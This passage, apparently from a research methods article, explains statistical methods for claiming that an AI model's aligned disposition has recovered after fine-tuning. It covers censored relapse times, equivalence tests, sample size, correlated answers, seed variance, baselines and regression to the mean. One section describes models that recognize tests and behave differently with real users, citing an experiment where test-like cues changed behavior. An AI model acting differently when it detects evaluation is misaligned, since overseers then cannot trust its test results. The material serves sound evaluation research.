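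Researchers need to define relapse beforehand, for example as a fall below the control's current rate by more than the margin, confirmed with a fresh set of answers. They can know the time of relapse only approximately, because a copy that passes at step 300 and fails at step 1,000 could have relapsed anywhere in between.

If a copy has not relapsed by the last test, its relapse time is *censored*, meaning researchers know only that it is longer than the follow-up. The copy might relapse one step later or never. Recording it as "never relapses" overstates how durable the recovery is, and recording the last test as its relapse time understates it.

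Suppose researchers plan to test ten restored copies after 300, 1,000 and 3,000 training steps. One has relapsed by step 300. The researchers then need the computers for other work, so they stop training three of the nine healthy copies. Of the six that continue, two have relapsed by step 1,000 and one more by step 3,000.

| Test | Copies still followed | New relapses | Share that passes this test | Estimated share with no relapse so far |
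|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 300 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| Step 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 60% |
| Step 3,000 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 45% |

The last column gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate that 45 percent of the copies are durable. This method uses each copy for as long as researchers observed it and multiplies the shares that did not relapse at each stage (0.9 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.45). A simple count gives 60 percent, since four of the ten copies relapsed, but three of the other six were followed for only 300 steps and could have relapsed later. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the decision to stop a copy had nothing to do with its condition. If the researchers had stopped those three copies because their scores were falling, 45 percent would be too high.

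With so few copies, the standard error of the estimate is about 19 points. Even if all ten copies had reached step 3,000 without a relapse, the true relapse rate by then could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A disposition that lasts through 3,000 steps of training on chat data may not last through 3,000 steps on code, so a claim of durability has to state the type of training as well as its length.

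### When a model recognizes a test

Most of these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. A model that can tell the two apart could pass every test in a schedule and still behave differently with real users. More questions of the same kind would not reveal this, because they would share the features that let the model recognize a test.

A model's ability to recognize tests can also affect comparisons between copies. Suppose the original model acts more cautiously when a prompt looks artificial, and fine-tuning makes it worse at noticing artificial prompts. Its aligned rate would fall even if its behavior with real users had not changed. If the recovery phase restored that ability, the rate would rise again, and the disposition would appear to have recovered.

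The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, words that suggest a test environment, such as "sandbox" and "simulation", made the model behave worse. That model had learned to associate misbehavior with a special mode, so it is a poor guide to other models. But the result shows that researchers can't assume test scores are an upper limit on good behavior.

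To measure the effect, researchers can write each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with the details of real work, such as ordinary file names, an untidy request and a plausible reason for it. They compare the two versions in the recovered copy and the control, using the formula for the extra effect of a cue. Kaplan's check found no link between drift and how test-like a question seemed, but it had no real user questions for comparison. Anonymized user requests would fill that gap where privacy rules allow their use.

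These comparisons cover only the signs that researchers think of. If both versions of a task contain a clue that neither the researchers nor their judges notice, the model can respond to it in both, and the two scores will match.

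## Statistical errors in claiming recovery

Even well-chosen tests lead to false findings of recovery if researchers misread the noise in the results or compare the results with the wrong numbers. Most of the remedies are old and take little extra work, though some require more training runs.

### "No significant difference" is not recovery

The lack of a statistically significant difference between a copy being tested for recovery and its control does not show that the disposition has recovered. Suppose both answer the same 200 questions, the control scores 90 percent and the copy 88, and the difference is not significant. The data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large loss. The fewer questions researchers ask, the more likely they are to miss a real loss and wrongly report recovery.

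An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers fix the margin m beforehand and start from the assumption that the copy differs from the control by at least m. They can claim equivalence only if the data reject this assumption in both directions, hence the name "two one-sided tests", or TOST. In practice, they calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between −m and +m. (A 90 percent interval leaves 5 percent on each side, so each of the two tests has the usual 5 percent error rate.)

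The width of the interval depends on how often the two models disagree. Let b be the share of questions on which only the control gives an aligned answer, and c the share on which only the copy does. The difference is c − b, and with n questions its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

With b = 8 percent and c = 6 percent, a margin of 5 points gives the following results, in points.

| Questions | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
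|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2 | 2.6 | −7.2 to 3.2 | −6.3 to 2.3 | Inconclusive |
| 800 | −2 | 1.3 | −4.6 to 0.6 | −4.2 to 0.2 | Passes |

The ordinary test, which uses the 95 percent interval, finds no significant difference in either experiment, but only the larger one supports a claim of recovery. In the smaller one, the copy could still be 6 points worse than the control, so the data don't show whether it recovered.

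A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found a significant gap between the languages in four of 12 models. Those gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the paper's 10-point margin.

If only a loss matters, researchers can drop one of the two tests and check only that the lower end of the interval is above −m. Using both tests also detects a copy that overshoots, for example by refusing far more often than the control.

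The result of an equivalence test can depend heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were at 0.03. The choice of margin therefore needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the groups of models to be distinguished were 30 to 48 points apart, and also reports results for 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) bases its margin of 3 points partly on how consistently human raters score the same translation. For a trained disposition, the choice should take into account the harm a single failure could do, so refusing to help with weapons needs a much smaller margin than declining an unneeded password.

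Researchers who did not fix a margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example, the smallest margin is 6.3 points with 200 questions and 4.2 points with 800.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) checked 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of model and task. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Equal aligned rates can hide similar differences. For example, a recovered copy might refuse more requests about fraud than the control but fewer about weapons.

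### Too few answers

Kaplan asks whether a rise in a model's misalignment rate from 0.4 to 0.9 percent would be a real change. With 1,000 answers from each version, the rise would be from 4 misaligned answers to 9.

To find how many answers the comparison needs, start with the variance of a single yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p). It is 0.00398 at a rate of 0.4 percent and 0.00892 at 0.9 percent. The two add up to 0.0129, so with n independent answers per model, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0129/n). For an 80 percent chance of a significant result (80 percent power), the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors:

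0.005 = 2.8 × √(0.0129/n)

n = 2.8² × 0.0129 / 0.005² ≈ 4,050

With 1,000 answers per model, the chance of detecting the change is only about 28 percent. Common behaviors are easier to test because the changes that matter are larger. For example, detecting a drop in the aligned rate from 90 to 85 percent takes about 680 answers per model by the same formula.

Equivalence tests need their own calculation. If two models disagree on a share p_d of the questions, Singh gives the required number as

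n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / m²

In one of Singh's cases, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on 17.66 percent of mathematics questions, although their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points. With a margin of 2 points, the formula requires 2,730 questions, but the evaluation had 1,000.

The formula gives too few questions for a two-sided claim. It gives each one-sided test 80 percent power, but both tests have to pass, which happens only 60 percent of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80 percent power overall and raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions. Singh's number is right if researchers care only about a loss, but it also assumes that the models truly perform the same. If a copy is really 2 points worse and the margin is 5, only 3 points remain, so the test needs almost three times as many questions.

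Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty largely cancel. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third. In Singh's data, a typical comparison needs 1,855 questions if both models answer the same ones, and 7,722 if researchers treat the two sets of answers as unrelated. Comparing a recovered copy with its control should also take fewer questions this way, since both come from the same original.

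Sampling several answers to each question also helps, up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the test would still have only 198 questions.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, a model that only slightly favors one answer gives that answer every time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which resampling cannot reduce.

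### Counting paraphrases and repeated samples as independent

A model that accepts shutdown in one wording of a question will probably accept it in the next. If researchers collect k answers to each question and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

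The design effect ranges from 1 at ρ = 0, where every answer counts as independent, to k at ρ = 1, where all the answers to a question count as one. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

Miller measured this on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. The design effect is therefore 1.88², or about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 answers are thus equivalent to about 710 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one.

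To distinguish 0.4 from 0.9 percent with ten paraphrases of each question and the same ρ, researchers would need about 14,000 answers per model instead of 4,050.

Q questions provide at most as much information as Q/ρ independent answers, however large k is. For the widely used set of eight misalignment questions, the limit would be about 29 if ρ were 0.28. The correlation ρ can be higher or lower, so researchers should estimate it from their own data.

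This mistake makes the interval too narrow, which produces false recoveries. Suppose researchers write four paraphrases of each of the 200 questions in the earlier example, and all four always get the same answer. They have 800 pairs of answers and get the interval in the second row of the table, which passes, but they have no more information than they had with 200. Kaplan cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. A 95 percent interval half as wide as it should be contains the true value only about 67 percent of the time.

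Researchers can correct this by resampling whole questions. They draw questions at random from their set, with repeats allowed, and keep all the answers to each question together. They then recalculate the difference, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, has tools for paired and clustered comparisons.

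### Treating one training run as a population

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes two models with the same design but different training seeds. In a paired test, their losses differed significantly, by 0.013 (95 percent interval 0.005 to 0.021). The difference was real, but it came only from chance in training. If one model had been a recovered copy and the other its control, a researcher might have attributed the difference to the harmful data.

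The uncertainty in a comparison between copies and controls has at least three sources:

variance ≈ σ²_seed / S + σ²_question / Q + σ²_sample / (S × Q × K)

S is the number of training seeds, Q is the number of questions, and K is the number of answers per question from each trained copy. The three σ terms are the standard deviations between seeds, between questions and between repeated answers. The table uses invented values of 3, 25 and 30 points for these terms, with 300 questions.

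| Seeds | Answers per question | Total answers per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 900 | 2.5 |

Adding two seeds reduces the standard error much more than collecting ten times as many answers. Researchers also can't estimate the variation between seeds from a single run, so with one seed and one answer per question they would report a standard error of about 2.3 instead of 3.8.

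Three seeds still give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, so a 90 percent interval has to extend 2.92 standard errors each way instead of 1.645. Even if the average difference from the control is exactly zero, the results pass a 5-point equivalence test only if the standard deviation between runs is below 3.0 points. With five seeds, that limit rises to 5.2 points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) bases an equivalence claim on three run averages and acknowledges that a paired test on individual questions would be stronger. For a claim about training, though, such a test could not replace more runs.

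One run can be enough for a claim about one model, such as whether the repaired copy a company plans to release has recovered. A claim that a kind of recovery training generally works needs runs with several seeds.

### The wrong baseline

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, 2026) show how much a conclusion can depend on how the control itself changes during further training. They studied cues such as "I believe the answer is B", which can lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise be right. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the cue.

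The researchers tried four methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. BCT trains on the model's output text, ACT on its internal activations, AttCT on its attention patterns (how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt) and RMCT on how often it gives the cued answer. All four made the models follow wrong cues less often. They then fine-tuned every model, including the original ones, for 125 steps on harmless instructions to see whether the habit of following wrong cues would return.

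The table shows how often a wrong cue changed a correct answer. The fourth column gives the rise in this rate as a share of the improvement from consistency training. The fifth column does the same after subtracting the original model's rise. Consistency-trained results are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Before | After 125 steps | Improvement lost | Lost beyond the original's change | Rise in log-odds |
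|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 58.9% | | | 0.40 |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6% | 18.5% | 19% | −8% | 0.54 |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1% | 33.0% | 36% | −4% | 0.44 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1% | 19.9% | 27% | 2% | 0.89 |
| Llama, original | 55.5% | 69.9% | | | 0.62 |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0% | 49.2% | 67% | −7% | 0.59 |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6% | 43.4% | 62% | 16% | 0.91 |
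| Llama, AttCT | 27.4% | 42.7% | 54% | 3% | 0.68 |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2% | 19.2% | 29% | 1% | 1.76 |

Consistency training with ACT lowered Gemma's rate by 24.9 points. Later fine-tuning raised that model's rate by 8.9 points and the original model's by 9.9, so the gap between them widened slightly, to 25.9 points. Without the comparison to the original model, about 36 percent of the improvement would seem lost. With it, the loss is within seed noise of zero for all four Gemma methods.

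The calculation that avoids the error is

(copy after − copy before) − (control after − control before)

Choosing an analysis in advance does not prevent this mistake. Gupta and colleagues predicted that every Gemma method would lose at least a quarter of its improvement on the uncorrected measure, and three of the four did.

The Gemma methods may have relapsed somewhat. For AttCT, the corrected loss was 3 percent with a standard deviation of 9 across three seeds, which gives a 95 percent interval from about −19 to 24 percent, so the method could have lost nearly a quarter of its improvement. This interval is too narrow, because the researchers fine-tuned the original model only once and the calculation leaves out the variation in that run.

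In some cases, the choice of questions added more uncertainty than the seeds did. For ACT on Gemma, the 95 percent interval for the uncorrected loss is 25 to 46 percent based on variation between seeds, and 3 to 73 percent based on variation between questions. The original Gemma answered only 98 of the relevant questions correctly without a cue. The results may also be biased in favor of BCT, because part of its training data came from the same source as the harmless instructions.

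A relapse can remain after subtracting the original model's change. On cue types absent from the consistency training, Gemma still lost 42 percent of its improvement under ACT and 50 percent under AttCT. Llama lost 29 percent under ACT and 31 percent under RMCT. Some of the initial improvements were small, which makes the percentages unstable.

A baseline can also fail if fine-tuning changes how well the scoring works. Gupta and colleagues first scored Gemma's answers from the first token alone. After the harmless fine-tuning, these scores no longer matched the full answers closely enough, so they rescored the relapse experiment using the full text.

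### The wrong scale

The last column of the table gives the same changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On Llama, the comparison between methods depends on the scale. In percentage points, ACT lost the most beyond the original model's change, and RMCT lost almost nothing beyond that change. In log-odds, RMCT's rate rose nearly three times as much as the original's and about twice as much as ACT's. The two scales also conflict on Gemma, where RMCT's corrected loss is only 2 percent but its rise in log-odds was more than twice the original's.

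The scales give different results because the same shift in log-odds changes the rate less near 0 or 100 percent, as in the ceiling calculation for Kaplan's results. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes a rate of 4 percent to about 10 percent, but a rate of 50 percent to about 73 percent.

Percentage points are better for estimating how many extra mistakes users will see. Log-odds are often better for comparing how far training has shifted models with different starting rates, but they are unstable near zero. Llama's starting rate under RMCT corresponds to about 5 of 119 questions, and a count of 4 would have increased the rise in log-odds by about 0.2. Gupta and colleagues describe both the corrected losses and the log-odds results as exploratory, so this experiment doesn't settle which method lasts longest.

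Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the results and publish the starting and final rates, so that readers can calculate the result on the other scale. The recovery fraction uses percentage points, so it shares that scale's limitation. A conclusion is safer if it holds on both scales.

### Selecting the worst results

To save computing time, researchers may run the recovery phase only on the copies that looked most damaged on the first test. Some of these probably looked worse than they were by chance. They will tend to score better on the next test even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

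Suppose 20 perturbed copies all have a true aligned rate of 80 percent, and researchers test each on 100 independent answers. Chance typically moves each score by 4 points, so the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 72.5 percent on average. If researchers retest that copy, its expected score is 80 percent, so it will appear to recover about 7.5 points on average without any training.

If the copies really do differ, the expected score on a second test is

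average of all copies + r × (copy's first score − average of all copies)

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If r is 0.5 and the average is 80, a copy that first scored 70 should score about 75 the next time.

Choosing tests has the same effect as choosing copies. For example, the drop on Kaplan's self-interest test was smaller on new questions. Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting a fresh set of answers after selecting the copies and before starting recovery, then measuring the gain from the fresh score. Running every copy through recovery is even safer.

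Sorting results into groups can create a pattern in the same way. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents facing coercion from an authority figure in 16 languages, and varied how many agents had a safety instruction. When all ten had the instruction, a keyword-based score called collective pathology rose in eight languages and fell in the other eight. Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by the direction of this change, then reported that the groups separated completely (p < 0.001).

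The sorting guarantees that result. If the instruction had no effect in any language, chance would still put about eight languages in each group, and the groups could not overlap. The drop in English was large and also appeared in a separate experiment, so the pattern is probably not all noise. But a fair test of the grouping has to use only runs that weren't used to define it.

### Finding thresholds in pilot data

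Small pilot experiments often suggest that a disposition recovers below some threshold dose and collapses above it, because a curve through a few noisy points will usually have a jump somewhere.

Fukui's pilot, run only in Japanese, tested 11 shares of agents with the safety instruction, from 0 to 100 percent, with two runs at each share. One of the hypotheses it produced was a threshold. If those runs varied about as much as runs in the main Japanese experiment, chance alone would make the largest jump between neighboring shares about 3 units on the pathology score. In that later experiment, the average score rose by only 1.5 units over the whole range.

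Fukui then tested for a threshold with 1,174 runs in 16 languages, comparing a straight line with one that bends at 50 percent. The comparison used AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes each extra parameter. Before the second stage of data collection, Fukui had decided to accept the bend only if it improved AIC by more than 2. It improved AIC by 1.5 for the pathology score and worsened it by 1.9 for a second score. Fukui concluded that the response was roughly linear.

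The result is a good reason to drop the threshold the pilot suggested, but not to rule out all thresholds. With one extra parameter, an improvement of 1.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, which is inconclusive. The test could have missed a bend at 20 or 80 percent. The analysis also combined languages in which the pathology score moved in opposite directions, so bends in different languages could have canceled out.

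Researchers who see a threshold in a recovery experiment should write down its location, train new copies at doses on both sides of it, and fit the two models to the new data alone. If they search for the location instead, the test has to account for the search. Five independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one false threshold, though tests on the same curve overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Researchers should also check the result in log-odds, since a steady change on that scale can look like a sudden drop in percentage terms.

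### What a claim of recovery should report

Singh recommends that a claim about a compressed model include a margin, a paired equivalence test, the rate of disagreement, the required sample size and the individual results. A claim of recovery needs more, because it also depends on training runs and a control:

- The margin, the reason for it and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the results.
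- The difference between the recovered copies and the control, with a 90 percent interval that treats whole questions as the unit, and the share of questions on which they disagree.
- The number of questions, answers per question and training seeds, with the smallest loss the experiment could reliably detect.
- The aligned rates of the copies and the control before and after the recovery phase.
- How the researchers chose the copies, tests and doses, and which analyses they added later.
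- Every answer with its score, so that others can repeat the calculation.
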